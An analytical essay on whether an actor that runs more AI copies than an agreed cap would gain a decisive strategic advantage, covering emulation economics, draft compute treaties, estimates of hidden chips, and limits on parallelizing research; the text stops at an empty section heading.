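# Whether running more AI copies than a limit allows would give a decisive advantage

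## AI copies, limits on their number, and what a decisive advantage means

A copy, or instance, of an AI system is one running process of a trained model. Training produces a large file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model on computer chips. The same weights can run as one copy or as a hundred thousand at once, each on a different task. If the copies are good enough to do research, the number that a firm or state runs matters in much the same way as the size of its research staff.

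A cap on copies would be an agreement limiting how many copies each firm or state runs, or how many chips each uses to run them. An actor that exceeds the cap, secretly or openly, is a defector, and one that stays within it is a compliant rival. The fear is that a defector's extra copies would put it so far ahead that nobody could stop it afterwards. If that is right, every party has a strong reason to break the cap before someone else does. If the extra copies would give a much smaller advantage, the cap could hold despite some cheating.

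### What a copy costs

An AI copy starts with everything the original has learned, so it doesn't need the more than twenty years it takes to raise and educate a human researcher. Bostrom (2004) made this point in *The Future of Human Evolution* about both AIs and "uploads", which are computer emulations of particular human brains. He thought that a population of uploads could double in days or less. The economist Robin Hanson calls such emulations "ems". In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes copying an em onto blank hardware with all its memories and habits. The two minds then diverge.

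The hardware still costs money. Gizmodo quoted Hanson on what an em would earn where hardware is quick to make and ems compete for work. In symbols, the wage falls to

w = h + T/n + e

where h is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one em, T the cost of training an em for the job, n the number of trained copies that share this cost, and e whatever extra it takes to draw a second competitor into the trade. With a million copies, T/n is close to nothing. The term h does not shrink in this way, since the millionth copy needs as much hardware as the first. This is the sense in which copying costs only computing power, and it is also why a limit on chips can serve as a limit on copies.

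### More copies, faster copies and more capable copies

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes minds that are faster than human minds, groups of many minds, and minds that are better in quality. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of that chapter, illustrates the difference with someone looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Extra minds help when they can divide the work, but they must spend some effort communicating. Human groups also benefit from the variety of what their members know, which copies of a single mind lack at first. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) expected large families of copies to be at a disadvantage in trades that depend on creativity.

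A cap on the number of copies doesn't limit their speed or capability. An actor could run the permitted number at four times the speed, or replace the model with a better one. Hanson estimates that the cost of running a brain emulation is roughly proportional to its speed over a wide range. If something similar held for AI models, one copy at quadruple speed would use as much hardware as four ordinary copies, so a cap on chips would limit speed as well as number. Neither kind of cap would stop an actor from switching to a more capable model that runs on the same chips.

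### Where the worry comes from

The idea that whoever copies freely will outgrow whoever holds back is more than thirty years old and began with emulated brains, or "uploads". Hanson imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and is content to copy herself as long as each copy can earn an acceptable living. Even a few uploads like her would keep copying until wages in the trade fell to the lowest that any of them would accept, and by then her copies might hold a large fraction of the jobs. Hanson argued that uploads "overly shy about copying would lose out", in both wealth and numbers. Uploads who copied wildly because they liked having many copies would grow numerous for a while and then lose out too, because a copy that does not earn back its cost is a bad investment. The argument therefore favours copying up to the point where another copy stops paying for itself, and a large part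 of the present question is where that point lies for AI research.

Bostrom extended the argument from individuals to whole powers. Suppose that one power protects minds that spend part of their time on play, art or friendship, which lowers its output, while its rivals maximise output. The rivals outperform it, and it becomes marginal, dies out or gives up its policy. A cap on copies is a similar restraint, since it also gives up output for the sake of something else. Bostrom thought that this selection could work quickly where minds reproduce quickly, and that powers which saw it coming might drop their restraint in advance. The only remedy he found was a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, such as a world government or a stable alliance. He claimed only that nobody had good grounds to rule out the bad outcome, not that it was likely. He also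 noted that being outcompeted can mean either losing everything or holding a steadily smaller share of a growing total. In the second case, a power that complies with the cap falls behind its rivals but is not conquered.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers the closest case to someone exceeding a limit on AI copies, a world in which some countries restrict emulations and one does not. With economies doubling in perhaps weeks, the unrestricted country could quickly gain "a preponderance of economic and military power", and a large enough lead might let it disarm the others. Other countries might abandon their own rules to avoid this.

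Much depends on the doubling time, which Shulman took from Hanson's work. Hanson estimates it at a few weeks, based on the time factories need to duplicate their own mass and on the historical trend in growth rates. In his account, an em economy grows fast chiefly because factories can turn out workers as quickly as other capital, and faster minds alone would add little. The country that outgrows its neighbours is therefore one whose stock of machines keeps multiplying. The early literature gives much less reason to fear a defector that runs more copies on a fixed stock of chips.

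Shulman's second reason to expect concentrated power was that copies with the same stable values could form "superorganisms", groups whose members would accept deletion for the good of the group. He thought such groups would be more productive and easier to coordinate. Hanson disagreed in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, arguing that contracts, trade and property rights already deliver most of those gains, and that copies adapted to different tasks may be impossible to merge back into one mind. He granted that organisations of ems might be somewhat larger than human ones, but saw no reason for them to reach a global scale.

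None of these writers had data on how much work additional copies do. They reasoned from economics and evolutionary theory, so their conclusions depend on their assumptions about growth. The concern has nonetheless lasted. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn that unregulated evolution among digital minds would favour whatever reproduces best in the very short run, and they call for rules on AI reproduction. Enforcing such rules would be hard. In 1994 Hanson expected that a ban would only delay matters without a world government or a strong agreement among many states, and that covert copying might continue even with such a government or agreement. In his later book, he allows that strong global coordination could limit copying, but only with surveillance that is itself hard to manage.

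### What existing proposals would limit

No limit on the number of AI copies is in force anywhere. The closest draft rules would limit how much computing power developers may use to train a model, or where owners may keep their chips.

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps in training). States would ban the development, possession and use of any system above that threshold, and would regulate systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP. They would meet at least once a year to review the thresholds, since better algorithms get more out of the same computation. The treaty would restrict which systems anyone may run, but a state could run any number of copies of a system below the moratorium threshold.

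*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft agreement that would ban training above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), require approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP, and restrict research into better algorithms. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. One H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and sixteen cost around $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so an illegal training run on unmonitored chips would be very slow.

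The draft allows owners to keep running existing models inside the monitored facilities and sets no limit on the number of copies. Scher and colleagues chose not to restrict inference (running a model, as opposed to training it) because such controls would be more invasive and they wanted to preserve the economic value of today's AI. But they acknowledge that controls would have to cover inference once someone had trained a model that could do catastrophic harm simply by running, or one that could automate a substantial part of AI development. A cap on copies belongs to that later situation. When training has stopped and existing models can do research, the number of copies is one of the few things an ambitious actor can still increase.

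Both drafts remain proposals. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will did not yet exist, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) still surveys only proposals. Finke assumes, pessimistically, that the signatories could not switch off one another's AI infrastructure. The main deterrent would then be damage to a violator's reputation, which would have to outweigh whatever the violator stood to gain.

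### Gain, lead and dominance

That gain could take very different forms. The smallest is a one-off increase in output, where the defector gets more work done each month by a fixed factor for as long as the extra copies run. In Shulman's example, an operator saves an emulation at its most alert moment and uses a fresh copy of that state for every short task, which might give a one-time, severalfold increase in output. Shulman contrasts this with using thousands of copies to test training methods, so that each generation starts out better than the last. Such improvements can build on one another.

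A lead is the number of months a rival needs to reach the leading actor's level. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A lead is lasting if it persists while the rival works to close it. A one-off gain in output does not necessarily produce a lasting lead.

The term "decisive strategic advantage" is Bostrom's, and *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes his definition: "the level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination". The same paper proposes a stricter definition, under which the leader must have an effective answer to every possible move by its opponents. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the standard depends on the period, because technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may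 also be much harder than destruction, because the dominant power must itself be safe from attack.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) examines whether artificial superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans, would give its first developer a decisive military advantage. It concludes that, to do so, the AI would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. If AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain such an advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, finds it plausible that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). His reason is that in a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones.

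These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Aschenbrenner's claim depends on an intelligence explosion. The United States now leads China in AI by about seven months but does not dominate it. The length of a lead is little guide to the advantage it gives unless one also knows how much AI capabilities improve in that time.

### The argument in six premises

The claim that breaking a cap would give a decisive strategic advantage rests on six premises:

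1. The defector runs many more copies than its rivals.
2. The extra copies yield much more research.
3. No other input, such as computing power for experiments, data or laboratory work, holds them back.
4. The resulting lead grows.
5. Rivals cannot copy the defector's advances quickly enough to catch up.
6. A lead of that size gives dominance.

A defector with many productive copies and enough of everything else they need gets a one-off gain in output. It gets a lasting and widening lead only if progress makes further progress faster and rivals don't obtain its discoveries. Even then, it dominates only if that lead can overcome rivals' defences, including nuclear weapons.

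An argument with six premises can be less likely to hold than any one of them. If, for illustration, each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six were true would be 0.8^6, or about 26 percent. The premises also affect one another. Very fast progress would make it more likely that a lead grows and that rivals fail to catch up, and a very large surplus of copies could make up for each copy contributing little. The argument therefore has to account for the size of the defector's surplus from the start.

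### A worked example

The example used from here on sets that surplus at four times the permitted number of copies, and all its figures are illustrative assumptions. Every actor starts with the same model and the same knowledge of algorithms. Each copy runs on one H100 equivalent, and the cap allows 20,000 copies. Actors use their remaining chips to test research ideas, for instance through small training runs.

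| Actor (illustrative figures) | Total chips, in H100 equivalents | Chips running copies | Chips for experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant rival | 100,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Same-chips defector | 100,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| More-chips defector | 400,000 | 80,000 | 320,000 |

The same-chips defector runs its extra copies on chips it already owns and had been using for experiments, so it has four times as many copies as its rival but only a quarter of the rival's experimental computing power. Inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing, because a count of them would show nothing wrong. The more-chips defector has four times the rival's copies and four times its experimental computing power, but must first obtain 300,000 chips that the rival does not have.

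## How many more copies than its rivals a defector could run

### From chips to copies

The number of copies an actor can run is its inference compute divided by the computing power that one copy needs:

N = C / c

The worked example sets c at one H100 equivalent. It is hard to say, though, how much a real model must run to do one person's work. Published estimates measure this in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes.

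The fullest calculation is Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, published in October 2025. OpenAI then had the equivalent of roughly 1.1 million H100 chips. About 44 percent of them, or 480,000, ran models, while the others did training and experiments. Chips in use reach only part of their peak speed (Epoch assumed 5 to 30 percent), so the chips running models performed around 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch also estimated about 20 trillion from the number and length of ChatGPT messages. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

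People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million people if a GPT-5 token were worth as much as a token of human thought. On software tasks that the evaluator METR had timed human programmers doing, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens for each hour a person would need, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older method, which divides computing power by an estimate of what a human brain uses, gives about 100,000. All these figures cover only tasks the model can already do, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees.

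Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, applied the same method to research. They took OpenAI's capacity as about 10^13 tokens a day and a researcher's day as 500,000 tokens. The second figure is the average that models produced on a benchmark of AI research tasks in runs of up to eight hours. This gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. The calculation assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost about as much to run as today's models. It also counts a developer's whole inference capacity, much of which now serves customers, so running all these researchers would mean turning customers away.

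Epoch's median works out at about fifteen human workers per H100 equivalent, so the worked example's single copy per chip could stand for a small team. For the comparison between actors this hardly matters. If a defector and its rival run the same model, c is the same for both and cancels out:

N(defector) / N(rival) = C(defector) / C(rival)

The workforce estimates span a factor of 750 from top to bottom, but the ratio of copies depends only on the ratio of chips.

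The exception is a defector whose model is cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running a model at a given level of capability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Part of the fall came from better hardware, but a substantial part came from better software. If better software alone cut the price ninefold a year, a defector about eight months ahead in efficiency could run four times as many copies as its rival on the same chips. But the defector would already need a research lead and would have to keep its methods from spreading.

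### More than the cap and more than the rivals

In the worked example, the defector runs 80,000 copies, four times as many as each compliant rival, but five such rivals would together run 100,000. Their larger total helps them only to the extent that they share their results. A hidden project may break an agreement with its first chip and still run far fewer copies than the firms that comply.

The defector's advantage also depends heavily on how rivals respond when they find out. A rival of the same-chips defector has 80,000 chips set aside for experiments and can restore parity by moving 60,000 of them to copies, as the defector did. A rival of the more-chips defector could not catch up this way, because even if it ran copies on all 100,000 of its chips, the defector could run copies on all 400,000 of its own.

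A defector therefore has to choose between hiding its extra copies and running as many as it can. Its rivals will stay within the cap if it cheats in secret, but then it can use only the chips it manages to hide. If it cheats openly, it can use all its chips, but its rivals then have every reason to exceed the cap too.

### What a secret project could hide

The most detailed estimates of hidden chips come from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its "Plan A", the United States and China bring nearly all AI chips into data centres that each side can inspect, and delay superintelligence until 2040. The team also modelled how much computing power China could hide. According to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026), the team was still revising the scenario and its supplements in late September, and the figures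 in circulation don't all agree.

The supplement on covert projects, quoted in a reader's comment under the same team's follow-up post, *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates how much computing power China could acquire without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal and both sides acted competently, it could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 percent interval). The commenter gives the median as 1.5 million H100 equivalents, which, according to a reply, doesn't account for detection. One of the scenario's authors puts the median at roughly 0.5 percent of world compute and thinks a secret American project could probably divert a similar amount. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, works from the pessimistic end. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing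 Plan A* (2026), he reports that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach a decisive strategic advantage.

In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, a secret project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half of those are used for AI research and development. The project therefore has one chip for every 200 that others openly use for research. A reader objected that the project takes more than ten years to make the progress that unrestricted developers would have made in about one. The reply was that much of the progress comes from computing power, and the project has very little of it.

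The same author nevertheless puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal at around 20 percent. This figure is a personal judgement, and it includes cases where the project is only on track to overtake and so forces the others to respond. A project so heavily outnumbered could still overtake because Plan A also limits how capable anyone's AI may become. That limit rises in steps and then stays for years at about the level of the most gifted humans, while the secret project can exceed it. The 20 percent therefore reflects the risk of a project breaking the capability limit over many years, and gives little support to the idea that a secret defector would win by having more copies.

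A secret project could also use other people's discoveries. The author estimated how much of the world's progress in AI capabilities would leak to such a project under three levels of secrecy. The author assumed that half of progress comes from algorithms and data, and half from larger training runs, whose results are stored in model weights.

| Arrangement | Algorithm and data progress that leaks | Model weights that leak | Total progress that leaks |
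|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency: all training code and algorithms are public | 67% | 10% | 38% |
| Filtered transparency: isolated auditors pass on agreed safety information | 47% | 1% | 24% |
| Algorithmic security: isolated auditors communicate almost nothing | 14% | 0.1% | 7% |

The total is the average of the two leaks, for example (67 + 10) / 2, or about 38 percent. The original table labels the 67, 47 and 14 percent as progress "defended", which must be a mistake, because the totals would then be about 22, 27 and 43 percent, and more secrecy would produce more leakage. Leaked progress can make the project's copies better or more efficient to run, but it doesn't give the project any more chips.

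### How far to trust the estimates

Smugglers have already moved a larger share of the world's AI chips than Plan A's figures allow for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents reached China through 2025 in violation of American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world's stock at somewhat more than 15 million in January 2026. Smuggled chips therefore made up perhaps 4 percent of the world's stock, three times the upper end of Plan A's interval.

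The comparison isn't quite fair to Plan A. The smugglers had to get past export controls, but no foreign inspectors were looking for the chips inside China, and the Chinese government was not helping to trace them. Under Plan A, both governments would control the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. Still, judging by the smuggling record, a figure as low as 0.5 percent would require much tighter enforcement than anything achieved so far. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about Plan A, report that about 99 percent of AI computing power sits in large data centres that states could declare, and that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

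Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide while they run. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100 equivalents, about what the 80,000 copies in the worked example would need. The site cost about $6.4 billion, and its computing equipment draws 170 megawatts. Epoch's analysts used satellite images to date the opening of each building, partly by looking for moving fans on the cooling towers. Running 500,000 H100 equivalents would take about a gigawatt at Horinger's efficiency, or about a third of that at the world average implied by The Decoder's figures, and newer chips will need less. A project could also spread its chips over many small sites, though it would then train large models somewhat more slowly.

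### When everyone else has fewer chips

A hidden project of a given size matters more when its rivals are allowed less computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, made this point about proposals to go further than Plan A by dismantling the world's chips and chip factories. He argued that a covert project with 100,000 chips would not confer much geostrategic advantage in Plan A, but might in a world with little other computing power. If negotiations about restarting AI dragged on into the 2040s, the project could spend a decade improving its algorithms and come within a few years of automating AI research while nobody else could compete.

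A critic replied that governments willing to destroy their own chip industries would be too afraid of AI to cheat, and that espionage would more likely than not expose a secret project, which would then be bombed. The critic also believed that chips mostly wear out after about five years, so a project with no source of new ones would eventually run out. The critic added that a secretly built AI would have fewer robots and data centres to take over in a world that had given them up. Another commenter disagreed that fear would prevent cheating, because each side would still gain power by building a stronger AI than the treaty allows.

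The critic's points bear on whether a hidden project would survive and what it could do with its AI, but they don't affect how many copies it could run. Suppose a project hides 0.5 percent of a world stock of 15 million chips and runs one copy on each, for a total of 75,000 copies. If its rivals may run only 20,000 each, as in the worked example, it has nearly four times as many as any of them. In Plan A, a share of the same size is trivial because compliant rivals go on using tens of millions of chips. A strict cap therefore makes hidden chips more valuable and requires better inspection.

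A larger permitted stock of chips also makes inspection harder. To rule out a hidden project of 100,000 chips, inspectors must account for 99 percent of the world's chips if there are 10 million, and 99.95 percent if there are 200 million.

### A firm that openly ignores the cap

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google has the most. The other four range from just over a million H100 equivalents at Oracle to just under 3.5 million at Microsoft.

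If one of these firms ignored a cap of 20,000 copies and ran a copy on each of a million chips, it would have fifty times as many copies as a compliant rival. Once its rivals also ignored the cap, the ratio of copies would fall to the ratio of chips, which is about 3.5 to 1 between Microsoft and Oracle and 1.4 to 1 between Microsoft and Amazon.

A company may also be unable to use all the chips it owns for research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Google divides its chips between its AI laboratory, its other businesses and its cloud customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied largely on other companies' chips. A laboratory that rents its chips can openly break a cap only if the owners allow it, and a government enforcing the cap can put pressure on the owners as well as the laboratory.

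A firm might instead try to outgrow its rivals. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If the two started level and kept growing at those rates, Anthropic would need nearly five years to reach four times OpenAI's spending. A firm would therefore be slow to build a large lead over rivals growing almost as fast, unless the cap stopped those rivals from growing.

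### A state with its whole stock

A government can pool the chips of all its companies. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated that consolidation alone would multiply the computing power of the largest American project by four or five. They thought that with investment on the scale of the Apollo programme, the United States could assemble about 27 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027, drawing about 7.4 gigawatts. They assumed ample political support and noted that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. Pooling on this scale would turn a typical large developer into something like the more-chips defector.

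The imbalance between countries is similar in size. OODA Loop's *Stargate of China plan emerges to challenge US as AI superpower* cites a 2025 estimate by Epoch that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and China had 15 percent. If the world stock is 15 million H100 equivalents, China has 2.25 million, close to the roughly 2 million implied by the smuggling estimate. The table is illustrative. It applies these shares to the worked example's cap and assumes that every chip runs one copy.

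| Defector | Chips, in H100 equivalents | Copies compared with a rival held to 20,000 | Copies compared with the other country's whole stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret Chinese project (0.5% of the world's chips) | 75,000 | about 4 to 1 | 1 to 150 |
| China, openly | 2.25 million | about 110 to 1 | 1 to 5 |
| United States, openly | 11.25 million | about 560 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

China could run more copies than the United States if the United States stayed within a strict cap, but not if it responded. China also could not easily close the gap by making more chips. Every leading AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei and will get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. This implies that the total computing power of Huawei's output will be about 1 percent of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei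 smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11 percent. Horinger should grow to 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028, which is still a small fraction of what the largest American firms own today.

By contrast, if the United States broke an agreement by running copies on all its chips, China could not match it with the chips it has. The US advantage of about five to one would last until China obtained more chips or the United States lost some. The first premise therefore holds most clearly for the United States, which was already ahead before any cap existed.

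Plan A treats open breakdown as a bigger concern than secret projects, and puts the chance that the deal collapses or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50 percent. The scenario's large stock of chips makes a secret project insignificant, but it also makes an open defection more dangerous. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that the researcher Tom Davidson criticizes this growing stock as "dry tinder", because if the rules failed, governments could quickly redirect it to the research that the deal had held back.

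The scenario limits a defector's advantage by making the chips easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. If either side tried to seize the other's chips, the owner would destroy them, and both countries would fall back on smaller reserves sized to preserve the balance from before the deal. An American defector would then have far fewer chips than before, but still about five for every Chinese one if the reserves kept the old proportions.

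## Research that cannot be divided among more copies

A firm that doubles its workers, machines, land and materials can make at least twice as many goods, because it can do everything it did before twice over. Doubling the inputs to research may not double the number of new ideas. Trammell (2026) starts from this contrast in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Ideas are "nonrival", meaning that any number of people can use the same one at once. A second copy of a blueprint is therefore worth nothing to someone who already has the first, and a second team that makes the same discovery as the first adds no new idea.

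Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, concludes that extra researchers speed up progress only if they can split the research into different useful tasks, work on them at the same time and combine the results. Routine work is easier to divide. A defector that uses four times the permitted number of copies to translate documents can expect about four times as many translations. But the feared advantage comes from research, and the argument's second premise is that extra copies yield much more research.

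### The parallelization exponent

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply a standard economic model of innovation to AI. Its usual form is

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

where A is algorithmic efficiency (how much AI capability a given amount of computing power yields), dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and L is the research effort at that moment. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as A rises. The parallelization exponent, λ, measures how well research divides: m times the effort gives m^λ times the speed. At λ = 1, twice the effort makes research twice as fast. Below 1 it gives less, because some researchers repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results.

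Small changes in λ matter a great deal when the increase in workers is large. With λ at 0.4, which forecasters have treated as a harsh penalty, fifty times the workers would do research only about 4.8 times as fast, since 50^0.4 ≈ 4.8. If λ is 0.5 (an illustrative value), the fourfold research effort in the worked example doubles the speed of research. The same effort would give 1.3 times the speed at 0.2 and about three times at 0.8. These figures apply to the more-chips defector, whose experiments grow along with its copies. The same-chips defector takes chips away from its experiments, so 4^λ is an upper limit on its speedup.

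Nobody has a good estimate of λ for AI research, because past growth can be used to estimate only the ratio λ/β. Cunningham and colleagues calculate this ratio by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1. This is equally consistent with λ and β both being 1 and with both being 0.5. But a fourfold increase in effort would quadruple the speed of research if λ is 1, and only double it if λ is 0.5.

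An inexpensive survey could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this survey to measure how well researchers and computing power substitute for each other. The answer about doubling both would also give λ. If managers expected 1.4 times the progress, λ would be about 0.5.

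A λ measured on human researchers might not apply to AI copies. When a scientific field expands quickly, the new researchers may be less able than the existing ones, which lowers the measured λ. Copies of a model are all equally able, so adding copies would not have this effect. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins would have. Developers could eventually train copies to differ from one another more than human researchers do, but at present they differ much less.

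If λ is low, a defector would gain more from running its copies faster than from running more of them. In the worked example, with λ at 0.5, running 80,000 copies at normal speed would double the pace of research. Running 20,000 copies at four times that speed might nearly quadruple it, at least for work that consists of thinking. A cap on the number of copies would allow this, though a cap on chips might not.

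### Steps that must come one after another

Some research steps cannot start until earlier ones have finished. The length of this chain is the serial depth of a project. Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl formulated in 1967 for computers with several processors, gives the effect on speed:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Here p is the share of the work that workers can do in parallel, N is how many times more workers there are, and S is how many times faster the work gets done. S never exceeds 1/(1 − p), however large N becomes.

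Suppose a project takes 100 days for a developer that obeys the limit. Twenty of those days go to steps that must be done in sequence, and the other 80 shrink in proportion to the number of copies. A developer that breaks the limit by running four times as many copies would finish in 20 + 80/4 = 40 days, or 2.5 times as fast. Half of those 40 days go to the sequential steps, so quadrupling the copies again would only cut the total to 25 days.

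The table compares this with a fixed λ of 0.66, chosen because it gives the same result for the first fourfold increase.

| Copies, relative to the rival (illustrative) | Days needed | Speed under Amdahl's law | Speed if λ stays at 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 40 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 25 | 4 | 6.3 |
| 64 | 21.3 | 4.7 | 16 |
| 256 | 20.3 | 4.9 | 39 |

The two columns agree when there are four times as many copies, but they differ by a factor of eight when there are 256 times as many. A value of λ that fits a modest increase in copies can therefore badly overstate the effect of a very large one.

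Amdahl's law assumes a fixed project, but a defector could use extra copies to start more projects instead of speeding up one. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, mentions this reply, known as Gustafson's law, but thinks that running more projects mostly helps to exploit existing knowledge. In Liang's model of people working with AI, the serial part of a task is the judgement that the AI cannot supply from what it already knows. Liang uses this to explain why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to compress a century of biology into five to ten years rather than five to ten months. The model does not cover AI that sets its own goals and works without human direction. Fully automated research would remove the human bottleneck, but one discovery might still have to wait for another.

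Computer science gives a separate reason to expect serial steps. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) compares easy and hard Sudoku puzzles. Several people could fill in many of the blanks in an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard one each number depends on others, and solving it takes a long chain of reasoning. Many easy puzzles may need as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy set.

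Formally, a problem is parallel if it can be solved by a circuit, made of layers of simple operations, with a manageable number of operations in each layer (at most polynomial in the size of the input) and very few layers (at most a power of the logarithm of that size). Otherwise the problem is "inherently serial". Liu and colleagues give the example of predicting the motion of colliding particles, since where the particles go next depends on every earlier collision. They hypothesize that for many important problems in machine learning, including reasoning and decision-making, progress requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation.

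The hypothesis relies on the widely held but unproven belief that some problems computers can solve in reasonable time are inherently serial. It also describes the hardest cases, which means many of the cases that come up in practice may still divide well. An approximate answer may be good enough to use and quick to compute in parallel. The hypothesis is also about single computations, whereas a research programme consists of many.

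Experiments are the clearest example in AI research of work that cannot be fully divided among more copies. Training a model is partly serial, because each update starts from the weights left by the previous one. Trammell points out that more computing power lets researchers run more experiments at once, but that shortening each one takes a technical advance such as faster chips. Researchers could not avoid the sequence by testing every possible model at once, because even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters were a single bit, there would be 2^(10 trillion) versions, far more than anyone could store.

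### Trammell's ceiling

A fixed λ implies that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a factory whose robots build robots. Its owner wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do that in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A sufficiently accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many of the tests at once, and better robots might later let them rebuild the whole factory much faster. At any given moment, though, the factory can use only a limited amount of research effort.

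Trammell calls whatever sets this limit "parallelization technology". It includes tools and methods for dividing work, carrying it out, coordinating it and combining the results. One example is the software that Anthropic developed to run many AI agents as a team. Trammell sets out the theory in a paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. In symbols, its central idea is

effective research = min(R, P)

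where R is the raw research input and P is the most that current parallelization technology can absorb. Whichever is smaller determines how much useful research gets done.

In the worked example, both sides start with the same knowledge, so they face the same ceiling on how many copies current methods can use. If the ceiling is 100,000, all 80,000 of the defector's copies contribute. If it is 40,000, the defector has only twice the rival's effective research, and with λ at 0.5 it works 1.4 times as fast as the rival instead of twice as fast. If it is 10,000, the defector's extra copies add nothing, and half of the rival's copies are surplus too. These ceilings are invented, and a real one would probably set in gradually, with each additional copy contributing a little less.

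Trammell thinks that in the past, parallelization technology usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers mattered more than the difficulty of dividing work among them. Automation could change that because it would enlarge the research workforce so much. Chan and colleagues estimated that one developer's computing power could do the work of about 20 million researchers. For a company that employs 5,000, that is a 4,000-fold increase, and a constant λ of 0.5 would imply research 63 times as fast. The staff of leading AI companies has grown only two- to threefold a year, so data from that growth provide little evidence about a 4,000-fold jump.

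### Three ways the ceiling could move

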